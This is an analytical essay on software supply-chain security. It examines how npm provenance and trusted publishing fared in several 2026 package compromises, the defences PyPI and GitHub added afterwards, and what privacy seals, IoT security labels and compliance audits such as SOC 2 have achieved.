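Build provenance contains no information about code quality. If the example library had a flaw like the one axios fixed in February, its provenance would still be valid. Provenance also doesn't record whether a second person reviewed the code.

Provenance covers only the package itself. Each dependency needs its own, so a careful user installing an average npm package would have about 80 records to check. The axios attacker put the malware in a dependency. If the attacker had built axios 1.14.1 through the project's official workflow, axios's own provenance would have been accurate.

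Provenance also can't show whether the maintainers wanted the build to happen. The record looks the same whether an attacker or a maintainer triggered the release.

### Eighty-four signed packages in six minutes

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). All 84 had valid attestations, which correctly listed TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch.

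One of TanStack's workflows ran code from an outsider's pull request with the project's own privileges. That code planted files in a cache of reusable files that the project's workflows shared. The release workflow later loaded the planted files, and the attackers' code used the workflow's identity to publish malware. The malware then spread itself to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

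Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the organisations hit downstream. The company reported in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the intruders got into its GitHub environment but not into its customers' production systems.

Provenance gave no warning of any of this, but a different badge might have. Scorecard's Dangerous-Workflow check is meant to catch mistakes like letting strangers' code run with a project's privileges, and OpenSSF gives it more weight than any other check. The aggregate score would have hidden the problem, though, because a project with a 0 on Dangerous-Workflow and full marks on every other check would still score 9.0.

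GitHub's records also contained a warning sign, since both workflow runs that published the malicious packages ended in failure. The release workflow's tests had found a problem, but by then the attackers' code had already published the packages.

### Were they Level 3?

Several reports said the TanStack packages carried valid Level 3 attestations. SLSA replied that the signatures were valid but the build system didn't meet Level 3. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, which doesn't require builds to be isolated. Level 3 requires a build system to prevent builds from planting files in each other's caches and from accessing the system's signing secrets. Following these rules would have blocked the attackers' route.

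I think the reply is technically correct but less reassuring than it seems. It is true partly by definition, since a service that allows this kind of tampering isn't Level 3. Security reporters evidently couldn't tell a Level 2 attestation from a Level 3 one, so ordinary users can't be expected to. A higher level also protects only users who refuse anything lower. If TanStack had used a Level 3 builder and attackers had found another way to publish, most people's tools would have installed the result without checking its level.

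SLSA concedes some of this in its account. It accepts that the mistake that let the attackers in falls outside its framework, and that the same mistake can expose publishing passwords in projects without provenance. It also accepts that no rule about attestations can protect users once hostile code is running inside a trusted workflow, because the resulting record is accurate.

### Signed from a stolen account

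Level 3 would have made no difference to the attack three weeks later on Red Hat, a large open-source software company. On 1 June 2026, attackers published more than 30 malicious packages under Red Hat's name on npm. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, they had taken over a maintainer's account and used it to put a counterfeit release workflow on short-lived side branches. The builds ran normally on GitHub, and npm accepted the packages, which had valid SLSA provenance.

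The attackers never touched the main branch, so a project could have scored 10 on Scorecard's Branch-Protection check and still been open to the same attack. Maintainers can close this gap by also tying their npm registration to a GitHub "environment", a setting that can limit which branches can publish, but they have to know the option exists.

A smaller attack in September used the main branch itself. It targeted dforge-mcp, a package that connects AI assistants to other software. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an investigation by the security company CloudSEK, which named the malware GHAPPIER. On 9 September, someone used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes. They changed the release workflow to publish without anyone's approval, then added the malware to the source code. Their first release wouldn't install, but the next one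 worked and was the latest version for just under 36 minutes.

The provenance for that release is still in Sigstore's public log, and it correctly lists the attacker's commit as the source. CloudSEK writes that provenance shows "where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest". The company found no flaw in GitHub, npm or the package. Anyone able to add code to the repository could publish, and the attacker had got that access, probably by infecting a developer's computer.

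A malicious version of another npm package, a code generator, also had valid provenance. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes how it collected passwords from the machines that installed it and used them to publish copies of itself on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, Ruby's package registry.

Trusted publishing gave these attackers a signature, which helped them look normal because careful users hope to see a release come from the usual repository through the usual workflow. It also benefited users. The public log and the repository's history recorded exactly which commit produced the malware, so investigators could reconstruct the GHAPPIER attack almost to the minute.

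### An abandoned name

In those cases, npm worked as designed. But in June 2026, the security company Bloom Security reported to GitHub a flaw in trusted publishing itself.

When a maintainer registered a repository with npm, npm stored only its name, such as `alice/prices`. GitHub also gives every repository and owner a permanent number and includes both numbers in the identity token, but npm didn't check them. So if Alice renamed or deleted her repository and left the npm registration in place, a stranger could claim the old name on GitHub and publish new versions of her package.

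Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed npm packages. Zorz reports that together they had over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average, so most were obscure. GitHub already retires some heavily used names when an owner renames or deletes an account. This protected some of the more popular packages, which Bloom did not count.

Bloom tested the attack on its own packages and produced a release with valid provenance for the stranger's repository. A user who compared the repository's name with the one on an earlier release could easily have found them identical. The permanent numbers would have differed, but few people would think to check them.

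GitHub announced a fix on 2 October, almost four months after the report. An unused registration now expires after 48 hours, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. It is unclear whether GitHub also did this for registrations that had published something before the change. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

### When the missing signature gave it away

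Provenance has also exposed a fake release, or at least could have. The best evidence is in npm's public data, where Tafani-Dereeper found that the genuine axios 1.14.0 has a trusted-publisher record and the malicious 1.14.1 has none. The maintainer's email address had also changed to one that the attacker controlled.

A tool could have blocked axios 1.14.1 by refusing any new version that didn't come from a trusted publisher when the previous version did. Willison (2026) notes in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* that the malicious versions also had no matching release on GitHub, which he thinks is a useful warning sign.

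npm applied no such rule. Axios had set up trusted publishing, but npm continued to accept uploads by the older route as well. "They walked around it", as VentureBeat puts it. In the maintainer's own account of the timeline, which Solar Designer passed on, outsiders first detected the attack at about 01:00 UTC, roughly 40 minutes after it began, and npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the missing provenance raised the first alarm. Analysts mostly used it afterwards, to work out what had happened.

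The simple rule would also have missed the other malicious version, 0.30.4. Axios published its older line of versions with a stored npm token, so the fake's lack of a trusted-publisher record presumably didn't distinguish it from genuine releases in that line.

The axios attacker also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and used it to delete warnings people had posted. The attacker could probably have published through the official workflow and received valid provenance, as the GHAPPIER attacker did in September. Using the workflow would have taken more work and left a malicious commit in a public repository that several other people watch. Trusted publishing therefore made axios harder to attack, but not impossible. An attacker who spends two weeks inventing a company can manage the extra work, and after the attacks on TanStack and Red Hat it would be unwise to expect many attackers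 to skip it.

According to the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, the campaign that targeted the axios maintainer also approached the maintainers of many other heavily used JavaScript packages.

### Hardly anyone checks

A signature protects users only if their tools check it. In *Package managers have an integrity problem* (2026), Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, tested 25 package managers, the programs developers use to install packages. He installed each one with its normal settings and, between it and its registry, set up a server that inserted malicious code into genuine packages. The attack succeeded if a sample program ran the code.

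Only two of the 25, Go and vcpkg, verified the integrity of every package they downloaded. Nine more, including npm, did so if the project had a lockfile, which records the exact version and hash of each dependency so that later installs get the same files. Another five needed both a lockfile and extra steps, and the remaining nine either didn't verify packages against a lockfile or had no way to.

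The results for signatures were worse:

| Does the package manager verify signatures? | Number out of 25 |
| --- | --- |
| Yes, by default | 1 (Go) |
| Yes, if the user sets it up | 6, including npm |
| The registry has signatures, but the checking is missing or incomplete | 9 |
| There are no signatures to check | 9 |

Ryan's test simulated a break-in at the registry. The attacks in this section were different, and hash checks wouldn't have helped much against them. A project whose lockfile specified axios 1.14.0 was safe on 31 March as long as nobody updated it. But if a developer installed axios for the first time during the three-hour attack, her lockfile would have recorded the hash of the malicious version, and every later check would have passed.

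npm has a command, `npm audit signatures`, which verifies signatures and provenance, but users have to run it separately. CloudSEK notes that the GHAPPIER release would have passed it. So a user who had gone to the trouble of checking would have been no better off than one who hadn't, and might have been more confident.

Provenance works best against attackers who don't have it, but only if someone notices that it's missing. Software that ignores missing provenance loses most of the benefit.

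### Warnings on PyPI

PyPI made missing provenance easier to notice in November 2026 by adding a tab to each project page that shows where its files came from (Pogorelec, 2026, *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab*). PyPI's publish attestations identify the trusted publisher that uploaded a file. Its build provenance attestations link the file to a commit, a build system and the build instructions. A release has full provenance if every file has at least one attestation of either kind, so full provenance does not guarantee SLSA provenance for every file.

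PyPI also shows a warning at the top of a project's page if the project used to provide attestations and has stopped, if a release comes from a different repository or workflow than before, or if only some of a release's files have attestations. An attack like the one on axios 1.14.1 would trigger the first warning. The TanStack attack would probably trigger none, because everything in its attestations was the same as usual.

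Checking whether a package has lost its provenance makes more sense than checking whether it has any. Nicole Harris, who works on PyPI's design, points out that many older releases and many projects that haven't set up trusted publishing have no attestations, and that this doesn't make them malicious. A company that refused every package without provenance would reject the example library, whose maintainer has done nothing wrong. Refusing only packages that had suddenly lost their provenance would reject far fewer, and a much larger share of those would deserve a second look. Some would still be innocent, for example if an organisation had changed its name.

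In July 2026 PyPI also began refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old. This stops an attacker who takes over an account from adding a malicious file to an old version that people already trust.

Few people see a warning on a web page when they install something, because they type a command or an AI coding agent types it for them. Zorz reports Bloom's estimate that agents install nearly 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, not counting dependencies. The estimate comes from a company that sells security products and is based on a few dozen organisations, but even 35 pages a month would be too many to read. The warnings would do more good if the install command displayed them.

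### GitHub changes the defaults

GitHub has mostly tried to block the attacks directly. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (2026), by GitHub engineers Ose and Steindler, lists the changes GitHub made to its workflows and to npm between March and July. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) describes those changes and the arguments they started.

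Under the changes, workflows that outsiders can trigger have read-only access to the shared cache, which closes the route the TanStack attackers used. Workflows also no longer fetch outsiders' code by default in the most commonly exploited situations.

Two of the new rules might have stopped the axios attack. npm now blocks a high-impact account from publishing for 72 hours after someone changes its email address or logs in with a recovery code. The attacker changed the email address before publishing and, the maintainer suspected, also used a recovery code. The maintainer was back online within about four hours, so the 72-hour block would have given him time to act. A future attacker could leave the email address alone. The axios malware started through a script that ran during installation, and npm 12 blocks those scripts unless the user allows them. The GHAPPIER malware started only when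 someone launched the program, so this change wouldn't have stopped it.

The most promising change is staged publishing, in which a new version waits on npm until a maintainer approves it with a second login step, such as a code from a phone. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GitHub recommends combining it with trusted publishing. With both in place, an attacker would need to take over the workflow and the maintainer's second login step. In the TanStack attack, 84 versions would have been waiting for approval, and somebody would probably have questioned them.

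Since September, maintainers can approve a waiting version only after npm has scanned it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). The same update lets a package have several trusted publishers. Previously it could have only one, so maintainers with more than one release process sometimes kept a stored token for the others. Axios's older line of versions had this weakness, though it isn't clear that the limit was the reason.

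But maintainers have to turn on both trusted and staged publishing. InfoQ notes that only the moderate changes arrive automatically, and that few projects use all of the strongest protections. The 2026 attacks hit projects that had turned on only one of the two publishing settings.

### Delays or signatures?

Programmers discussing the changes on an online forum disagreed about whether delays are the right tool. One said he had bought the expired domain behind a sole maintainer's email address for eight dollars, which would have let him reset the maintainer's password and send code to about 70,000 companies. He argued that a 72-hour delay would have made no difference in that case.

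He and others want maintainers to sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions (the organisations that assemble and ship complete Linux systems) have done since the 1990s. He says npm has rejected such proposals for a decade, even when signing would be optional. InfoQ attributes the rejections to a fear of deterring contributors.

Signing with maintainers' own keys would have helped in the expired-domain attack, because resetting the password wouldn't have given the attacker the maintainer's key. I'm less sure about the other attacks. The axios attacker controlled the maintainer's computer and could probably have used any key stored on it. A key on a separate device that requires a touch for each signature would have been safer, but staged publishing gives much the same protection.

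Another commenter replied that Linux distributions are safer mainly because few people can publish updates and because updates take time to reach users. He pointed out that an attacker who controls the build system can get it to sign anything, which is what happened at TanStack a few months before. His argument also explains why a delay can work even when the attacker has a valid signature, since attackers can't fake a package's age and scanning companies usually find malicious packages within hours. Npm removed the malicious axios versions in about three hours.

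### What else would help

SLSA and CloudSEK propose several further measures, which would catch different attacks. The table shows my estimate of which measures would have exposed each release if the project had adopted them and users had checked.

| Measure | axios 1.14.1 | TanStack | Red Hat | GHAPPIER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning when a package loses its provenance | Yes | No | No | No |
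| Level 3 isolation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Independent rebuild from the main branch | Yes | Probably | Probably | No |
| Source attestation showing a second person's review | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alert when a failed build publishes something | No | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

A source attestation is a signed record of how a commit got into the repository. It can show whether branch protection was on, whether the project's review rules were followed, and who took part. Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification added a Source Track for these records. A company could require both build provenance and a source attestation before installing a package. The GHAPPIER attacker added code to the main branch with one stolen account and would have needed a second account under such a rule.

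TanStack's source attestation would have shown no problem, because the code in the repository was clean and the malware got in during the build. The rule would also exclude every project with a single maintainer, including the example library. Like Scorecard's Code-Review check, it could be defeated by a patient attacker who recruits or invents a reviewer.

Independent rebuilders take a project's source code, build it on their own machines and publish the result in their own repository. Users who install from a rebuilder avoid problems introduced by the project's build system. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces an identical file, a rebuilder can also compare its file with the official one, and a difference shows that something is wrong. At TanStack, the official packages contained malware that wasn't in the source, so a clean rebuild should have differed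 from them. At dforge-mcp, the malware was in the source, so a rebuild would have contained it too.

Many builds aren't reproducible, often for trivial reasons such as a date stored in the file. Every such package would look suspicious until someone fixed its build. Rebuilding also takes computing time and staff, and users have to trust the rebuilder instead of the original builder.

An alert when a failed build publishes something would take much less work. SLSA estimates that it would have detected the TanStack attack within minutes. GitHub is in the best position to provide one, since it runs the workflows and owns npm. The alert would sometimes be false, for example if a workflow published a genuine package and then failed to send an announcement. It would also be easy to avoid, because an attacker who controls the build could make it finish without an error.

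For attacks like GHAPPIER, CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever someone changes the conditions that start a release workflow. In GHAPPIER, that change came 14 minutes before the workflow could publish, which is enough time for an automatic block but probably too little for a sleeping volunteer to respond.

Users already skip the checking, and all these records add to it. SLSA addresses this with the verification summary. A trusted organisation checks a package's build provenance, source attestation and any other evidence against a stated policy, then publishes one signed result. A user's tool then verifies a single signature for each package. A summary might show that a package comes from a Level 3 builder and that two people approved every change.

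A verification summary is itself a security badge, and like the Baseline it doesn't average results. Its value depends on the policy and on the organisation that signs it. If the policy required only valid provenance from the expected repository and workflow, all 84 malicious TanStack versions would have received a passing summary.

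## What have security labels on other products achieved?

Users of a verification summary rely on an outside organisation to check the evidence, as they do with privacy seals on websites, government security labels on smart devices, and the security reports that companies hire auditors to write. These schemes have a discouraging record. Sites with the best-known privacy seal were more likely to be bad than sites without it, and in 2026 anonymous accusers alleged that a start-up had produced hundreds of nearly identical security reports. Government device labels seem better in principle, but the main experiments on them measured buyers' reactions, which are weak evidence of whether the devices are secure.

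### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

In the 2000s, websites could apply to a "trust authority" for a seal to show on their sign-up and checkout pages. The best-known were TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, the latter part of the Better Business Bureau, an American body that handles complaints about businesses. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with these seals behaved better than others.

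Edelman took his data from SiteAdvisor, whose automated system tested websites without requiring them to apply. The system entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The table shows his results for about half a million of the most visited sites.

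| Sites | Rated trustworthy | Rated untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBB privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBB privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A shopper who noticed the TRUSTe seal should therefore have become more suspicious. The result held after Edelman adjusted for popularity and for the type of address, such as .com or .org. He also considered whether TRUSTe's members ran more complicated sites, which have more ways to fail the tests. When he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the link was weaker but still statistically significant.

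A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe had never promised. TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send or forbid it from bundling spyware with its programs, so a site could follow them all and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman replies that users don't know the rules and treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. This seems right, and it applies equally to a Scorecard badge, since few people who see a score of 7 know which checks went into it.

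TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed certification and that every site that passed had to change something first. But these figures describe only how much work applicants did. A site can rewrite its privacy policy to TRUSTe's satisfaction and keep sending hundreds of emails a week.

### Adverse selection

Economists call this problem adverse selection. In insurance, for example, people who expect to need cover are the keenest to buy it, and the insurer can't easily tell them apart from everyone else. A seal can attract the wrong customers in the same way. A shop that everyone already trusts gains little from one, while a shady site gains visitors who would otherwise have left. If the certifier barely checks, both face about the same fee and paperwork, so the shady site has more reason to apply.

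Edelman reasons that a seal should raise a user's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In his data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones.

In theory, users should learn to ignore such a seal, and sites should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that this takes a long time because users learn slowly and the first members give the seal a good reputation. Reputable companies founded TRUSTe, and none of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings. The untrustworthy share rose to 1.8% by January 2000 and 3.4% by January 2006. The last figure is below the 5.4% in the table because it covers all members, including those outside the most visited sites. Edelman had no ratings from the 1990s, so he assumed that sites that behaved badly later had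 always done so.

The BBB privacy seal seems to have avoided the problem. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules. But the evidence is weak because only three of the 287 sites were bad. The difference from other sites wasn't statistically significant, and among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, those with the seal appeared more likely to be bad.

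BBB's stricter privacy seal also failed to grow. BBB had issued only 631 seals and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. Its looser "reliability" seal had about 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy than privacy seal holders.

### The certifier's customers

TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year. Edelman points out that a certifier earns a fee only if it approves a site. About 53 of TRUSTe's members in January 2006 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's ratings. TRUSTe would have lost up to $424,000 a year in fees by removing them, and keeping them cost it nothing until the public noticed.

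TRUSTe rarely acted against members. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet and found nothing wrong, but New York's attorney general later discovered that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, against its privacy policy. Esther Dyson, who co-founded TRUSTe, said the organisation lacked the "moral courage" to criticise violations.

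Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for careless certification and publishing the complaints they receive. Liability would be a big change, because TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications. It would also raise the price of a seal, since a certifier that could lose a lawsuit would have to check more and buy insurance.

### Would buyers pay for a safer device?

Even an accurate label gives manufacturers a reason to improve only if buyers understand it and care. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues tested this with 180 Americans. IoT, or "internet of things", refers to everyday devices that connect to the internet, and the study used a smart speaker and a smart smoke detector, each priced at $60.

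People tend to exaggerate what they would pay when no money is involved. An earlier survey by the same team, *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers’ Risk Perception*, asked 1,371 people about hypothetical purchases. This time the researchers used a list of choices. In one, participants chose between a $35 discount on a speaker that would get no security updates and a $35 discount on the same speaker with automatic updates. The discount on the speaker with updates then fell by $5 in each row, down to $10. Someone who switched to the one without updates when the discount fell below $20 was willing to give up about $15 for updates.

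The researchers told participants that they would draw one row at random and honour the choice, so participants had a reason to answer truthfully. In fact the speaker didn't exist, and everyone received $10 and an explanation.

In the first part of the study, 130 people considered one feature at a time. They would pay about $12 more for a device with automatic updates than for one with none, and about $13 more for one with a password than for one without. These premiums are a fifth of the device's price. However, participants wouldn't pay extra to replace a password with multi-factor authentication, mainly because they found it a nuisance. Manufacturers that adopted only the features that sold devices would therefore leave it out, although experts value it enough that the OSPS Baseline requires project maintainers to use it.

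Participants understood most of the label's terms but often misunderstood two. About 60% misunderstood "no access control", which means that the owner can't control who uses the device. Almost all of these participants thought it meant that the manufacturer had no control over the device. Over half misunderstood "identifiable cloud storage", often thinking that only they could log in and see their data. Both terms describe poor protection, but many participants took them as good signs. Those who understood the terms would pay about $4 more for better protection.

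In the second part, 50 people saw complete labels. They would pay significantly more for a device with no security information than for one whose label disclosed poor practices, because they assumed the unlabelled device was about as good as others on the market. So under a voluntary scheme, a manufacturer with poor security is better off not labelling its devices. Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023) quotes Emami-Naeini recommending a mandatory label for this reason.

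The $12 premium is probably more than people would pay in a real shop. Participants saw one security feature at a time, with no brands or reviews to distract them. The researchers also recruited only people who were at least moderately interested in buying both devices, and 159 of the 737 who finished the screening questions completed the first part of the study.

### Three government schemes at the end of 2026

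Singapore has run a labelling scheme since 2020, the United States is still setting one up, and the European Union has passed a law that makes security a condition of sale. The table compares them.

| | Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme | US Cyber Trust Mark | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In use | No labelled products on sale yet | In force, with most duties starting in December 2027 |
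| Is it compulsory? | Not for most products | No | Yes |
| Who tests | The manufacturer at levels 1 and 2, an approved laboratory at levels 3 and 4 | Laboratories, by methods still under discussion | The manufacturer for most products, an outside body for some riskier ones |
| Who pays | The manufacturer | Private organisations and manufacturers, with no federal money | The manufacturer |
| How long it lasts | Up to three years | Three years proposed | No expiry date, but the manufacturer must usually fix vulnerabilities for at least five years |
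| If a product falls short | The agency acts when someone finds a problem | Procedures still under discussion | Large fines |

Singapore's security label for consumer IoT devices has four levels, according to IoT Australia's *Singapore launches security labelling for consumer IoT devices* (2020). The manufacturer submits a declaration with supporting evidence for the first two, and an approved laboratory tests the device for the other two. Level 1 covers basics such as unique default passwords and software updates, and Level 2 adds evidence that the manufacturer considered security while designing the product. At Level 3, the laboratory examines the device's software, and at Level 4 it also tries to break into the device.

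Singapore's Cyber Security Agency told Cybersecurity Magazine that it designed its labelling scheme to be flexible so as not to stifle innovation. Other governments are less willing to accept a manufacturer's word. Finland recognises only levels 3 and 4 because its own label requires independent testing, according to the agency's answers to common questions. South Korea also requires at least Level 3. Germany accepts Level 2, according to UL's *Singapore Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme CLS Certification*.

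The application fees are low. GoBusiness' *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT (Level 2)* lists a fee of S$142, and the GoBusiness page for Level 3 lists S$633, presumably before the laboratory's bill. A government agency that charges S$633 has much less reason than TRUSTe to keep a bad customer. But the manufacturer still deals directly with the laboratory, so the laboratory still has some of that incentive.

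The US Cyber Trust Mark has had a slow start. The Biden administration announced it in 2023 as a voluntary label that shoppers would recognise, like the Energy Star mark for efficient appliances. A QR code on the box would link to details such as how long the manufacturer will provide security support. The law firm Wiley describes the programme's history in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, first chose the testing company UL as lead administrator, but UL withdrew in December 2025 during an FCC review of its alleged ties to China. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Nextgov/FCW that the FCC could simply have required UL to test outside China.

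The nonprofit ioXt Alliance took over as lead administrator in April 2026, and the FCC now hopes to see labels on products in 2027. *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (FCC, 2026) states that the government won't pay for the programme. The organisations that issue the label must cover the lead administrator's costs, and will presumably recover them from manufacturers. The FCC conditionally approved two more of these organisations in August. Having several makes it easier to label many products, but a manufacturer could then choose the least demanding one. The FCC keeps ultimate control of the programme and could prevent this if it checks for it.

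Officials are still deciding how long the Cyber Trust Mark should last before renewal. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that a committee of stakeholders asked for renewals every five years to reduce manufacturers' costs, while the FCC's staff prefer every three because threats change quickly. Officials may also require more frequent checks on baby monitors, security cameras and children's products. The FCC is still seeking comments on other matters, including complaints and noncompliant products, according to *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026).

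A manufacturer could also be sued if its labelled device is hacked. The FCC refused to protect labelled products from lawsuits, so the label is a public promise that a customer could use against the manufacturer. Edelman wanted roughly this liability, but for the certifier. The risk gives honest manufacturers a reason to be careful, but it also gives every manufacturer a reason not to seek the label, since they make no such promise about an unlabelled product.

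The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require the CE marking, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules, on most products with software in them, including software sold on its own. Most manufacturers will assess their own products, so the mark will often be self-declared, like Singapore's Level 1. Some riskier products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment. The Act differs from Singapore's scheme in its penalties, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products.

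The Act matters for free software because it requires due diligence on components. If a speaker company builds the example library into its product, it must make sure the library doesn't weaken the product's security. The library's maintainer, who gives her work away and earns nothing from it, has no such duty. The company must also tell her about any vulnerability it finds in her code.

OpenSSF's *From Sigstore to CRA Readiness* (2026) describes how Sylva, an open-source project that builds cloud software for telecoms operators, wanted to verify the provenance of its dependencies but found that most had no signatures or attestations. Sylva's developers scan these components themselves, patch them where necessary, and sign their own statement about the result. Thousands of companies could end up repeating this work on the same libraries.

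To reduce the duplication, the Act allows the European Commission to set up voluntary attestation programmes for open-source software. Companies that use a library, and public bodies, could start or finance its assessment, so the maintainer wouldn't have to. The value of these attestations will depend on how the Commission designs them. Eddie Knight, writing for OpenSSF (2026), compares attestations to ways of proving who you are. Stating your name carries less weight than showing a photo ID, which carries less than an ID the other person can look up in a database. He adds that the stronger forms are a waste of effort when little depends on the answer.

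### Measuring the devices themselves

These schemes' rules set out what a device must do to earn a label, and the experiments show how buyers respond to labels. To find out whether labels make devices safer, researchers have to test the devices, as Edelman tested websites.

Singapore would be a good place to test whether labelled devices are more secure, because its scheme is six years old. Emami-Naeini and colleagues cite a scan of about 16 million home networks, which found that more than 40% of households worldwide had at least one vulnerable smart device. Researchers could repeat such a scan in Singapore and compare labelled with unlabelled devices of the same type, price and age. The comparison would still make the scheme look more effective than it is, since manufacturers with secure products can get a label most easily and are likely to apply first.

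Researchers could address much of this by running the same tests on the software that each manufacturer shipped in 2019 and in 2026. If labelled products improved more than the same manufacturers' unlabelled ones, the scheme would deserve some of the credit. The tests should cover the label's requirements and include unannounced checks, because otherwise a manufacturer that fixed only its default passwords would look like a success.

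### Certificates for companies

Companies also have their security practices certified, usually because a large customer demands it. In the United States, they commonly get a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm reviews a company's security controls and gives its opinion of them. A Type I report covers the controls on a single date, and a Type II report covers how well they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard with a similar purpose.

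Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* explains that security compliance paperwork can decide whether a company wins a contract. The paperwork takes months to prepare, but Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, promised to do it in days by having AI agents collect evidence and write reports. In January 2026 it claimed more than 1,000 customers.

In *Delve*, the anonymous group DeepDelver (March 2026) accused the company Delve of inventing evidence and writing conclusions for audit firms that simply approved them. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that the group consisted of former customers working from a leaked spreadsheet. The group alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, that drafts contained conclusions before the client had submitted any evidence, and that Delve fabricated minutes of board meetings.

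Delve denied fabricating reports, and its chief executive called the allegations misleading. DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026) reports that an employee then gave DeepDelver internal screenshots and videos. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, reportedly asked the company to leave its programme, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*.

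Auditors use templates, so similar wording is only weak evidence of fraud, though identical mistakes are harder to excuse. The allegation that conclusions were written before any evidence arrived is far more serious, because if it is true, no audit could have taken place.

All 259 of the Type II reports recorded no security incidents, which Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning* describes as extremely unlikely. The odds depend on how common reportable incidents are. If one company in 100 had an incident during the period, 259 clean reports would happen about 7% of the time. If one in 20 did, the odds would be about one in 600,000. Many of Delve's customers were probably small and new, with few incidents and few people looking for them, so the clean reports are weaker evidence than the article suggests.

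The incentives are worse here than they were at TRUSTe. Delve's customers paid for reports that their own customers would accept, and a quick, easy audit suited them better than a thorough one. The companies reading the reports needed thorough audits, but they neither chose nor paid the auditor. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear legal responsibility. This should make them read the reports more carefully, and apparently anyone who compared two of Delve's reports would have noticed something odd.

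### What carries over to free software

Adverse selection is a danger for free software too, in a slightly different form. The maintainer of the example library gains nothing from a badge except possibly more users, who bring more bug reports, while someone who wants people to install a malicious package has a much stronger motive to get one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20 of 1,000 new packages are malicious, and that 5% of honest authors and 25% of attackers get a badge. Then 5 of the 54 packages with a badge are malicious (about 9%), compared with 15 of the 946 without one (1.6%). Attackers already buy GitHub stars, so an easy badge that people trusted would probably attract them as well.

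Scorecard largely avoids this problem because, like SiteAdvisor, it doesn't depend on anyone applying. A maintainer can decline to display a low score but can't keep the project out of the results. The Best Practices Badge lacks this protection because projects choose whether to apply. Edelman's test would suit the badge well, since a researcher could compare the share of malicious releases, or of exploited vulnerabilities, among projects with the badge and similar projects without it.

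The hope that buyers will reward security doesn't carry over to free software. A speaker company can spend $5 per device on updates and charge $12 more, but a free library has no price to raise, so its maintainer does any extra security work in her own time. Singapore's S$633 labelling fee is trivial for a manufacturer, but a volunteer has no reason to pay it, let alone the laboratory's bill.

Somebody else would have to pay the auditors. Under the EU's attestation programmes, this could be the companies that use the software. These companies want accurate audits of libraries they are considering. But once a library is in a product they sell, a bad result means expensive work, so they may prefer an auditor who finds nothing. A shared fund would help if it chose the auditors and paid them the same regardless of their findings.

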